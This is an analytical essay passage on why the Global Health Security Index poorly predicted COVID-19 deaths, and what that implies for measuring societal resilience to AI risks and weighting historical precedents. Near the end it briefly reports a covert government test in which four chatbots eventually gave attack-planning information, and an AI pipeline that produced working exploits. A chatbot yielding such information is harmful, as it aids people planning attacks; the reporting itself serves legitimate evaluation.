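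For biological threats, that chance came with COVID-19. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their preparedness for biological threats. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases about two months after the index came out.

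### How the index works

The 2019 Global Health Security Index had six categories, 34 indicators and 85 sub-indicators, based on 140 questions (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*). Researchers answered the questions from public sources, such as laws and official plans. Anyone can therefore check a score, but a country gets no credit for a plan it keeps secret and may get too much credit for one that nobody has practised. Some indicators are simple headcounts. For example, a country gets full marks for its epidemiology workforce if it has at least one trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people.

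The table shows three countries' 2019 scores, with world ranks in brackets, from *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020).

| Category | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing outbreaks | 83.1 (1) | 68.3 (10) | 55.0 (27) |
| Detecting and reporting them | 98.2 (1) | 87.3 (6) | 36.7 (107) |
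| Responding quickly | 79.7 (2) | 91.9 (1) | 58.1 (21) |
| Health system | 73.8 (1) | 59.8 (11) | 45.2 (32) |
| Following international norms | 85.3 (1) | 81.2 (2) | 59.4 (39) |
| Risk environment, such as political stability | 78.2 (19) | 74.7 (26) | 77.2 (23) |
| Overall | 83.5 (1) | 77.9 (2) | 54.0 (35) |

The world average was only about 40, and the index concluded that no country was fully prepared. Its country ranking attracted more attention than this warning. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, Donald Trump held up a chart of the ranking and said the United States was rated number one.

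By 15 May, Britain had reported 495 COVID-19 deaths per million people, the United States 260 and New Zealand about four.

### Early studies

Most studies of the index report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Below, a negative correlation means that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, and a correlation near zero means that the score did not help predict deaths.

Haider and colleagues found a correlation of +0.31 between index scores and reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. After they adjusted for other factors, the scores did not predict deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. Countries with higher scores were not much quicker to find their first case. The risk of infected air passengers arriving from China explained most of the differences in timing.

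Countries can volunteer for WHO's own assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, which they use mainly to track their own progress. Its scores closely matched the index's and were no better at predicting deaths, so the problem was not limited to the index's questions.

Abbey and colleagues, several of whom worked at Johns Hopkins, ranked 36 rich countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and Britain 35th. The Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. But recoveries counted for a quarter of the ranking, and the recorded recovery rates were 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible, and 0.45% for Britain. Britain did have a high death rate, but its low rank also partly reflects poor record-keeping.

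### Trust and corruption

In 2022, Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues published a much larger study in the *Lancet*, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated how many people had caught the virus, including those who never took a test, and what share of them died. They adjusted both estimates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. Neither the GHS Index nor the WHO evaluation had a meaningful link with either adjusted measure.

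Countries where more people said they trusted the government or one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. The researchers calculated that if trust caused this difference, and every country had at least as much trust between people as Denmark, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in government gave about 13%.

Trust might matter because officials can't watch everyone they ask to stay at home. But the calculation holds only if trust itself reduces infections, which is uncertain. Trusting countries tend to have other advantages, and a government that performs well also earns trust. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

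### A correlation that changed sign

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, argued that early critics had judged the index too soon. He followed 20 European countries with broadly similar age structures and reasonably good data. The correlation between their scores and their COVID-19 death rates was +0.52 in mid-2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, and was −0.55 in mid-2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021.

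Much of the reversal comes from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, which had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 countries in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look well defended because the invaders have not yet attacked in force. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only 20 countries, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing that large.

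He also found that income per person predicted excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) about as well as the index did. By mid-2021, excess mortality had a correlation of −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with income per person.

### Allowing for age

Older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19, and rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, allowed for this with a *comparative mortality ratio*:

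ratio = excess deaths ÷ expected deaths

A country's expected deaths are the number it would have had if people in each age group had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as in the United States, the reference country. A ratio of 1 means that the country had about as many deaths as expected.

Suppose the reference rates are 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people aged 65 or over. Two countries each have 10 million people.

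| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 8 million | 9.5 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 + 20,000 = 28,000 | 9,500 + 5,000 = 14,500 |
| Excess deaths | 21,000 | 17,400 |
| Excess deaths per million people | 2,100 | 1,740 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The older country has more deaths per million, but it did better than its age structure would predict, while the younger one did worse.

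Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was +0.11 before this adjustment, which could easily be chance, and −0.39 after it. The adjusted correlation means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. The link held when Ledesma and colleagues allowed for income. Each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, so a country scoring 60 would have a ratio about 0.84 below that of an equally rich country scoring 40, a large difference when the world average was 1.79.

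The result also depends on which death estimates are used. The original estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, the Seattle estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Many of these countries do not register most deaths, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models.

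Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two groups relied too much on official COVID-19 counts. That may be true, since a post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the country had reported. But a model that predicts unrecorded deaths partly from the quality of a country's healthcare would by itself tend to produce a correlation with the index. Ledesma and colleagues say their analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness, which is too strong for a result that two of the three data sources do not support.

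Several of the paper's authors also had a stake in the answer. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell helped create the index and wrote its 2021 report, and three of the eight authors worked at NTI. The paper lists these affiliations but declares no competing interests. The authors deserve credit for publishing a comparison that weakened their own case, but they should have told readers about their stake more plainly.

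### Islands and economic groups

Matt Boyd, Nick Wilson and colleagues in New Zealand later separated islands from other countries. Higher index scores were associated with lower age-adjusted excess mortality in non-island countries, but not in islands. An island can control arrivals at a few ports and airports, which may matter more than anything the index measures. Countries even lost marks for closing borders or otherwise restricting travel during an outbreak without international support.

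Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not need a model to fill in missing deaths. For each year of the pandemic, they calculated how far deaths exceeded the 2015–2019 trend.

In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average, and emerging ones scored 47.4. Within each group the link was weaker, and in most years it was not statistically significant. Much of the overall pattern therefore came from the difference between the two groups.

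Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study does not show that preparedness is useless among similar countries. It also leaves out most of the poorest countries, where a working laboratory might make the most difference.

### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four main reasons why the scores and the deaths did not match better. They call for different remedies.

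Poor data on deaths explains some of the early results. A country that tests more people finds more COVID-19 deaths, so good surveillance can make a country look as if it failed. But poor data can't explain all of the results, because the link also weakened in the 59 countries with good records.

The index may also omit or underweight things that matter. Public confidence in government is only one of its dozens of sub-indicators, but in the 2023 study it had a correlation of −0.37 with the mortality ratio, almost as strong as that of the entire index. Government effectiveness, another single item, had a correlation of −0.60. The only category that stayed linked to lower mortality under all three sets of death estimates was the risk environment, which covers factors such as inequality and infrastructure and is the category least specific to pandemics. The evidence on trust is less consistent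 than the *Lancet* study suggests, however, because Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between trust in medical advice and mortality after adjusting for income.

A third possibility is that countries had the capacity but did not use it. The United States scored 98.2 for detection, but in February 2020 its public health laboratories received faulty test kits, and federal rules kept many other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. Officials had some warning of such confusion from an exercise between January and August 2019, in which the US health department rehearsed its response to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China. A draft report that October, the month the index came out, described officials who were unsure which agency was in charge.

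The index's creators defend it on related grounds, saying that it is an inventory of resources and plans and was never meant to predict how a country would perform. That is reasonable, but if a high score is compatible with a disastrous response, a good response can't count as evidence for the score either. Goldschmidt concludes that a predictive index would have to forecast government decisions years in advance, which he thinks is hopeless.

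Finally, the scores may mostly reflect wealth. Rich countries can afford laboratories, but also sick pay, uncrowded housing and early vaccines. If those other advantages saved most of the lives, a poor country that built similar laboratories would benefit less than its higher score implied. The European and 2026 results suggest this. The 2023 study found a link between scores and deaths even after allowing for income, but only with one set of death estimates.

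Wealth probably explains much of the link that appeared after 2020, but unused capacity fits the American case better. The United States was rich and had the world's highest score, yet Ledesma and colleagues found that 40 of the 57 high-income countries they studied had lower mortality ratios.

### An index for risks from AI

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, apply the same approach to harm from advanced AI. Developers test what a model can do, but the damage also depends on where people use it. Instructions for attacking a hospital's computers are more dangerous in a country whose hospitals never update their software. The framework sorts indicators into three groups:

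- *Vulnerability* is the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- *Coping capacity* is what a country can use during and just after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- *Adaptive capacity* is longer-term measures that reduce the risk or the damage, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They tried it on Australia for two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The table gives some of the results.

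| Group | Indicator | Result for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5, compared with an average of 4.6 in rich countries |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with at least ten staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5%, compared with an average of 19.5% |
| Coping | Real-time disease surveillance (GHS Index) | 100 out of 100 |
| Coping | Cybersecurity workers, estimated from accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub | 1.8 million developers, 19th in the world |
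| Adaptive | Oversight of research that could be misused (GHS Index) | 50 out of 100, second in the world |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% |
| Adaptive | Plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, compared with a NATO standard | B−, a grade given by Claude |

Gandhi and colleagues did not add these up into a score. Their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, as they had no definition of how much resilience is enough and no comparable results for other countries. Rankings are a poor substitute. Australia, for example, ranked second in the world for oversight of risky research even though it did not require suppliers to screen DNA orders.

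The biological half of the trial relies heavily on the GHS Index, so the dispute over the index and COVID-19 also applies to it. Australia got full marks for real-time surveillance and its epidemiology workforce. In the 2023 study, these two indicators had correlations of only −0.12 and −0.11 with the mortality ratio, weak enough to be due to chance. These capacities might matter more in a deliberate attack than they did in the pandemic, but nobody has tested that. The trial also counts Australia's perfect score for risk communication twice, once as coping capacity and once as adaptive capacity.

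Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in a given country. This makes more sense for accidents than for attacks, because a criminal in a well-defended country can use a model against a hospital in another country.

### Extending the framework to companies

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to companies that supply AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It uses 16 indicators to assess how such a company makes society more or less able to cope when its agents fail. The vulnerability indicators include how widely the company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. The indicators of coping capacity include ways to stop an agent quickly and undo its mistakes, and those of adaptive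 capacity include outside testing and public reports of incidents.

A trial on 21 public Microsoft documents used 306 keywords to find relevant passages, of which 142 were kept. The documents were strong on agents' identities and permissions, tests of agents' abilities, and security products. They were weaker on commitments that might cost the company money, such as firm limits on what agents may do, duties to shut them down in an emergency, and compensation for people the agents harm.

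Risk thresholds had 25 matching passages, more than any other indicator, yet firm limits set in advance were one of the gaps. Counting passages would have missed this gap, because a company can discuss a limit at length without promising to keep it, so the researchers had to read them. They acknowledge that they measured what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does, and that nobody has yet checked whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents.

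### What a score measures once AI does the work

Indicators like these are indirect. A published pandemic plan matters mainly as evidence that a country has people who know what to do in a pandemic. It was fairly good evidence when writing a plan took such people months, but it is weaker now that a language model can write a convincing one in an afternoon.

Suppose 50 of 100 countries have a capable response team. Of those 50, 45 have published a plan, and so have 10 of the 50 countries without such a team. A country with a published plan then has an 82% chance (45 out of 55) of having a capable team. Once AI makes plans easy to write, 48 of the first group and 40 of the second publish one, and the chance falls to 55% (48 out of 88). The average score has risen because more countries have plans, but no country has become better at handling an outbreak.

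Headcounts can understate or overstate a country's capacity. An epidemiologist with good software may do the work of three, so counting epidemiologists against the old standard of one for every 200,000 people would understate what a country can do. If they have stopped practising the analysis themselves and the software fails during an outbreak, the same count would overstate it. The number of programmers on GitHub is an even weaker guide to a country's cyber defences when one person can direct many coding agents.

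AI may also do the scoring. Claude has already graded an Australian emergency plan, and Simons and colleagues suggest using language models to classify documents from hundreds of companies. That would make such studies much cheaper. But if a model also wrote the documents, good grades might show little more than that a similar model rates such writing highly.

Performance is harder to fake. Public health agencies have begun to use a target called 7-1-7, which calls for detecting an outbreak within seven days of its start, reporting it within one day, and completing the first steps of the response within another seven. In a review of 41 outbreaks in five countries, about a quarter met all three deadlines. The target measures elapsed time, whether a person or a program spots the outbreak, so it remains meaningful when an agency adopts AI.

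Small outbreaks happen often enough to show whether a country is improving, whereas decades may pass before a pandemic tests an index's scores. But small outbreaks test only some of the abilities a country would need in a pandemic. A health ministry that stops a cholera outbreak in one district within two weeks may have no way to persuade a whole country to stay at home.

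## How much the historical analogy is weakened

No index has reliably predicted how well countries will handle a catastrophe. The obvious alternative is to count how often governments contained past hazards and expect a similar rate in the future. That inference rests on three premises.

1. Past institutions contained a certain share of the hazards they faced.
2. The next hazards will be about as hard to contain.
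3. The institutions that face them will be about as good at the job.
4. Those institutions will therefore contain about the same share.

AI puts the third premise in doubt. A new industrial gas might damage the atmosphere as CFCs did, but the journals, newspapers and ministries dealing with it would work differently from those of 1987.

### Twenty invented hazards

Suppose past institutions contained 19 of 20 hazards. To estimate the underlying containment rate, a statistician can start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This starting point, the *prior*, is Beta(1,1). Each contained hazard adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second, so the result is Beta(20,2).

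For any Beta(a,b):

mean = a ÷ (a + b)

standard deviation = √( ab ÷ ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1)) )

The mean here is 20 ÷ 22, or 0.91. The standard deviation, which measures how far the true rate is likely to be from that estimate, is 0.06.

If AI has changed the institutions so much that each past case should count as only a quarter of a case, the record adds 4.75 successes and 0.25 failures, which gives Beta(5.75,1.25). The mean falls to 0.82 and the standard deviation rises to 0.135. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described this kind of discounting in 2000 as the *power prior*, and medical statisticians use it when an old trial is only partly comparable with a new one.

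| Weight of each past case | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of containing all of the next five hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.91 | 0.06 | 65% |
| Half | 0.875 | 0.09 | 56% |
| Quarter | 0.82 | 0.135 | 46% |
| None | 0.50 | 0.29 | 17% |

Discounting the record lowers the estimate only because the prior mean of 0.5 is well below the record's 95%, so the lower estimate doesn't show that AI makes institutions worse. If past institutions had contained just 4 of the 20 hazards, full weight would give a mean of 0.23 and quarter weight a mean of 0.29, so the same discount would raise the estimate. Because discounting only adds uncertainty and moves the estimate towards the prior mean, we need evidence about the institutions themselves to tell which way they are changing.

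New evidence also changes the estimate more when the historical record is discounted. If governments failed to contain the next two hazards, the full-weight estimate would fall from 0.91 to 0.83, and the quarter-weight estimate from 0.82 to 0.64.

The method assumes that every past case loses some relevance, but AI might instead either leave the old rate intact or make the whole record irrelevant. If there is an 80% chance that the old rate still holds, the mean is 0.83, almost the same as at quarter weight, but the standard deviation is 0.22. Two people can therefore agree on the mean and still disagree a lot about how badly things could go.

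### Choosing the weight

The choice of a quarter as the weight needs a separate argument, because the arithmetic doesn't show that it is right. Weights between a tenth and a half give means between 0.725 and 0.875.

The best way to judge how much AI weakens the historical analogy is to go through the past cases one at a time, asking who found the hazard, argued about it, wrote the rules and enforced them, and whether people still do that work in the same way. The amount of AI that an institution uses is a poor guide. A ministry where everyone has an AI assistant for email may still decide about chemicals as it always did, while a journal that uses no AI may receive more AI-written submissions than its editors can read.

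The ozone hole would then get a fairly high weight, because scientists still measure ozone with similar instruments and customs officers still have to identify what is in a cylinder. The dispute over leaded petrol would get a lower weight, because it depended on a supply of studies that a company could now produce far more cheaply. These weights are judgements, and one careful person might give a case a half where another gives it a tenth.

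### Institutions have changed before

Printing, railways and nuclear weapons also changed institutions, and societies mostly coped. A defender of the analogy can say that the past success rate already reflects institutions that kept changing, so one more change is no reason to discount it.

This is a good reason to give the historical analogy more weight, but only as far as AI's changes resemble the earlier ones. The earlier changes usually transformed one or two institutional functions within a few decades, and people outside the affected institutions could repair the damage. AI is reaching laboratories, newsrooms, inspectorates and foreign ministries at about the same time.

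Suppose 8 of the 20 invented hazards appeared while a technology was transforming one of the responsible institutions, and governments contained 7 of those 8. These 8 resemble the present more closely than the other 12, so each might count as half a case and each of the others as a quarter. The mean is then 0.83 and the standard deviation 0.12. This estimate is slightly firmer than if every hazard counted as a quarter of a case, but much less firm than if each counted as a full case.

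Historians could test the objection by comparing hazards that appeared during such upheavals with those that appeared in quieter periods. Nobody seems to have done this, and there may be too few cases to learn much.

### Decades to adapt

Institutions might also keep up if AI spreads slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained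 and managed workers.

The same essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades of gradually harder road tests because mistakes could kill people. If regulators, courts and ministries adopt AI with similar caution, the historical record deserves heavy weight. Institutions often needed a decade or more to correct the damage done by earlier technologies, and slow adoption would give them that long again.

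Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing the release of a product with its use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But they add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing such a model automatically. Millions of people started using AI differently because a supplier changed a setting, and they didn't have to learn anything. The same could happen to an agency's staff from one week to the next.

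Slow adoption also protects an institution only from its own use of AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal at all. He accepted that it would affect jobs slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that their argument from slow diffusion was about jobs and that they had never relied on it for misuse. They wrote that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

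Paper mills and lobbyists can use AI before the institutions they write to have adopted it. If a lobbyist uses AI to write 5,000 comments, the agency has to read them even if it has never bought an AI product. If outsiders change their methods in months and the agency takes ten years to change its own, slow diffusion makes the mismatch worse. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that governments adapt well. They describe American state capacity as "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points", and they note in their guide that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

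They have kept to their timescale since then. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan again says "decades, not months or years". But in the 2025 guide they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until" such a break occurs.

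In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) come close to accepting that the institutions will change. They announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt. They call institutions an important source of stability, but say these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose" and that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace.

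A thoroughly reformed agency may well be better, but its old success rate is weaker evidence of how well it will perform. Slow diffusion of AI therefore justifies giving the historical analogy a high weight only while institutions stay much as they were. Once they adapt, trust in them has to be based on how well they adapted.

### Forecasts and designs

Lessons about particular mechanisms can still apply when the overall success rate has become a poor guide. For example, the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members would give countries a reason to join even if nobody knew how often treaties succeed.

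Narayanan and Kapoor use history selectively. They use the spread of electricity to predict how fast AI will spread, but they refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because they see no useful *reference class*, a set of similar past events like the car accidents that insurers use to set premiums.

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are mostly looking for ways to govern AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that much of this work doesn't depend on AI being like a nuclear bomb, although critics often dismiss the comparison because the two are so different.

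Some researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted the argument that two powers able to destroy each other will both hold back. They proposed that states deter a rival's bid for dominance by being able to sabotage its AI projects. Other researchers study failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in America's lead. Even a failed plan can widen the range of proposals people will discuss, by showing that serious officials once considered giving up that much sovereignty.

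The nuclear case is of very little use for forecasting. If it counts as one contained hazard, which is debatable, it raises the estimated chance of containment from 0.50 to 0.67 at full weight and to 0.56 at quarter weight. Hatz notes that scholars in the field acknowledge the problem of having a single case, and that nobody can rerun the Cold War to see what else might have happened. Despite these limits, a negotiator can still learn why the Baruch Plan failed.

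Still, people have to operate any mechanism, and AI may have changed how those people work. This may weaken some lessons in Hatz's review more than others. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies took so much information from the Manhattan Project that a leading AI developer should expect rivals close behind, and so should not put off safety work until the last moment. That lesson depends on leaks and competition, so changes in regulators or newspapers do little to weaken it.

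Akash Wasil and colleagues apply a rule from nuclear safety to AI developers, who must show that their risks are below a set limit. The rule works only if officials can tell good evidence from bad. If a company can generate 10,000 pages of safety analysis in a day, and the regulator has to use a similar model to read them, adopting the rule will not reproduce the scrutiny that made it work in nuclear safety.

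Some reforms also depended on pressure from outside government. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) reviews an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that journalists and organised workers forced American politicians to restrain the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Chesterman writes that such institutions "barely exist today". He thinks disinformation made with AI has worsened the decline of journalism, though American unions had weakened long before that. Antitrust law is still available, but a government that copies those reforms may lack the public pressure that got them enforced.

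*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches them to different kinds of AI rather than choosing a single precedent.

| Kind of AI | Suggested model |
|---|---|
| Serious risk of broad harm, expensive to acquire and use, with physical parts that officials can monitor | Nuclear technology, with a broad international structure |
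| Minimal risk | The Internet |
| Easy to obtain but possibly very dangerous | Genetic engineering, with caution about copying the rules for encryption |

The history of encryption in the United States partly supports that caution. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in a way for it to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his encryption code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

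RAND's approach specifies when a design should transfer, but its conditions mostly concern the technology: what it costs, who uses it and whether it has parts that officials can control. Another condition is whether people agree about the risks, which depends partly on institutions. By affecting how people reach agreement, AI could change whether a design should transfer, even if the regulated technology stayed the same. A biotechnology regulator would therefore also have reason to reconsider its own regulatory model.

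The best-known criticism of the nuclear analogy has a similar gap. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons to reject the analogy. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and smugglers have reportedly brought many restricted chips into China. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's military value rises gradually with its performance.

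These are strong reasons not to expect controls on AI to work as well as controls on uranium. But all three concern the technology, not the institutions that control it, and would be just as strong if every ministry and newspaper still worked as it did in 1968, when governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They are therefore no reason to discount past institutions' record of containing a new virus or solvent.

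Horowitz and Kahn still look to precedents, recommending bodies and agreements that manage widely available technologies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Law of the Sea and the US Food and Drug Administration. The FDA requires a company to submit evidence before it can sell a drug, a design that depends on reviewers rather than on a scarce ingredient. Frances Kelsey read the thalidomide application herself, whereas her successors can use Elsa, the agency's AI assistant. A government that copied the FDA now would have to choose between these ways of reviewing evidence, and only Kelsey's has been in use for decades.

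## Whether AI raises or lowers overall capacity

Giving part of a drug reviewer's job to software may improve one function of government and weaken another. These functions depend on one another, so adding up AI's good and bad effects can give the wrong answer about overall capacity.

### Weak links and backups

Imagine that a country contains a dangerous chemical only if four things happen: scientists find the harm, the public takes it seriously, the government makes a rule, and officials enforce it. If each has a 0.9 chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all four succeed is

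0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

AI then raises scientists and rule-makers to 0.99, but it also fills public debate with junk, so that debate works only 0.7 of the time. The chance becomes

0.99 × 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.62

Two functions have improved and one has worsened, and the country is less likely to contain the chemical. Averaging the four functions can hide this decline. If debate had fallen only to 0.73, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.90 to 0.9025, but the chance of containment would still have dropped to 0.64. A preparedness index that averages its categories could hide a similar decline.

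The answer changes if one function can stand in for another. Courts, for example, can sometimes make an agency act without much public pressure. In 1976 a US appeals court ordered the EPA to list lead as an air pollutant after an environmental group sued. Suppose a lawsuit works in half the cases where public debate fails. The probability that either debate or the courts succeed is then 0.95 before AI (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) and 0.85 afterwards (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5).

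| Backup for public debate | Chance of containment before AI | Chance after AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Courts, which work in half of the cases where debate fails | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Courts that worked this way before AI but now fail whenever debate does | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In this example, AI makes the country safer if the courts are independent. The courts would need to work only about one time in five for AI's benefits to outweigh its harm. But if judges and the public come to rely on the same supplier's model, one mistake can mislead both, leaving no backup.

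Nobody knows the real probabilities, and in practice the functions are not independent, since good evidence also improves debate. The arithmetic is still a reason to pay most attention to the function that is getting worse, and to whether anything else could do its job.

### Tools for protection

The case for optimism is that people can choose which functions AI strengthens first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach now often called *differential development*. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply this idea to AI in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which argues for speeding up the development of AI tools that could help humanity avoid extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

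*Epistemic tools* help people see what is coming and judge which information to trust. An AI forecaster would need a good record before officials had to rely on it. Building that record takes time for rare events, because nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until that year. Officials would also have to act on forecasts they disliked, and the 2019 American flu exercise suggests that a warning alone may not be enough.

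*Coordination tools* help groups reach agreements and keep them, perhaps by negotiating for them or by checking compliance without revealing secrets. A tool for checking compliance is of little use if only one side accepts it, so rival governments would have to agree on the software and test it before a crisis begins, even though they have less reason to do so then.

*Risk-targeted tools* deal with a particular danger. They include software that screens DNA orders, detects outbreaks or protects AI models from theft, as well as AI that does research on AI safety. An agency or company can often start using such a tool without a rival's consent. But DNA screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, because a buyer who means harm needs just one supplier that doesn't. Getting nearly every supplier to screen takes rules as well as software, and the United States has been slow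 to introduce them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up useful tools, such as collecting examples of past mistakes to train them on, building tests of how well they work, and persuading companies to give them computing power. They think this might bring a popular tool forward by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by many months or even years. They also point out that anyone can build a helpful tool, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require competitors to agree. They roughly estimate that 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful tools.

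Developing a protective tool a few months faster could put it ahead of the danger it addresses, but people remain exposed until the tool is adopted. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 24, the tool against it arrives in month 27, and agencies take a year to adopt it. People are exposed for 15 months. If developers finish the tool six months sooner, it arrives in month 21, before the danger, but people are still exposed for nine months. Cutting the adoption time by six months would reduce the exposure just as much. To eliminate it, agencies would have to adopt the earlier tool within three months.

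In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues look for ways to reduce the harm from dangerous capabilities that have already spread, because they expect stopping the spread to become harder as more developers build advanced AI. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. A bank worried about cloned voices, for instance, could stop accepting a voice as a password, call customers back before large transfers, and refund those who lose money.

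This kind of adaptation can come in time only if the first company to have a capability tells the bank about it before criminals have it too. The bank also needs a reason to pay for adapting. If its customers bear the losses, it may do nothing until a regulator forces it to.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, also assumes that some safeguards will fail. Its chapter on resilience covers ways to absorb shocks and recover from them, including stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. General measures such as spare hospital beds don't depend on anyone predicting the right danger, so timing matters less. But governments have to pay for them before the shock, when they look like waste, and there is still little evidence about which measures work against harm from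 AI.

### The same tools in other hands

In software security, it is hard to speed up protection without also speeding up attacks. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that a prototype had found and patched 948 serious flaws in Linux, an operating system that many servers use, for about $1.2 million. The prototype had also produced working attacks that exploited them, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*. Human experts still have to review each patch and administrators have to install it, whereas an attacker with a similar system needs only one computer that nobody has updated.

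Chatbots raise a similar problem outside computing. The US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four leading chatbots and found that each eventually gave information that could help someone plan an attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator eyes AI safety hearings*. OpenAI replied that the test used an older version of ChatGPT.

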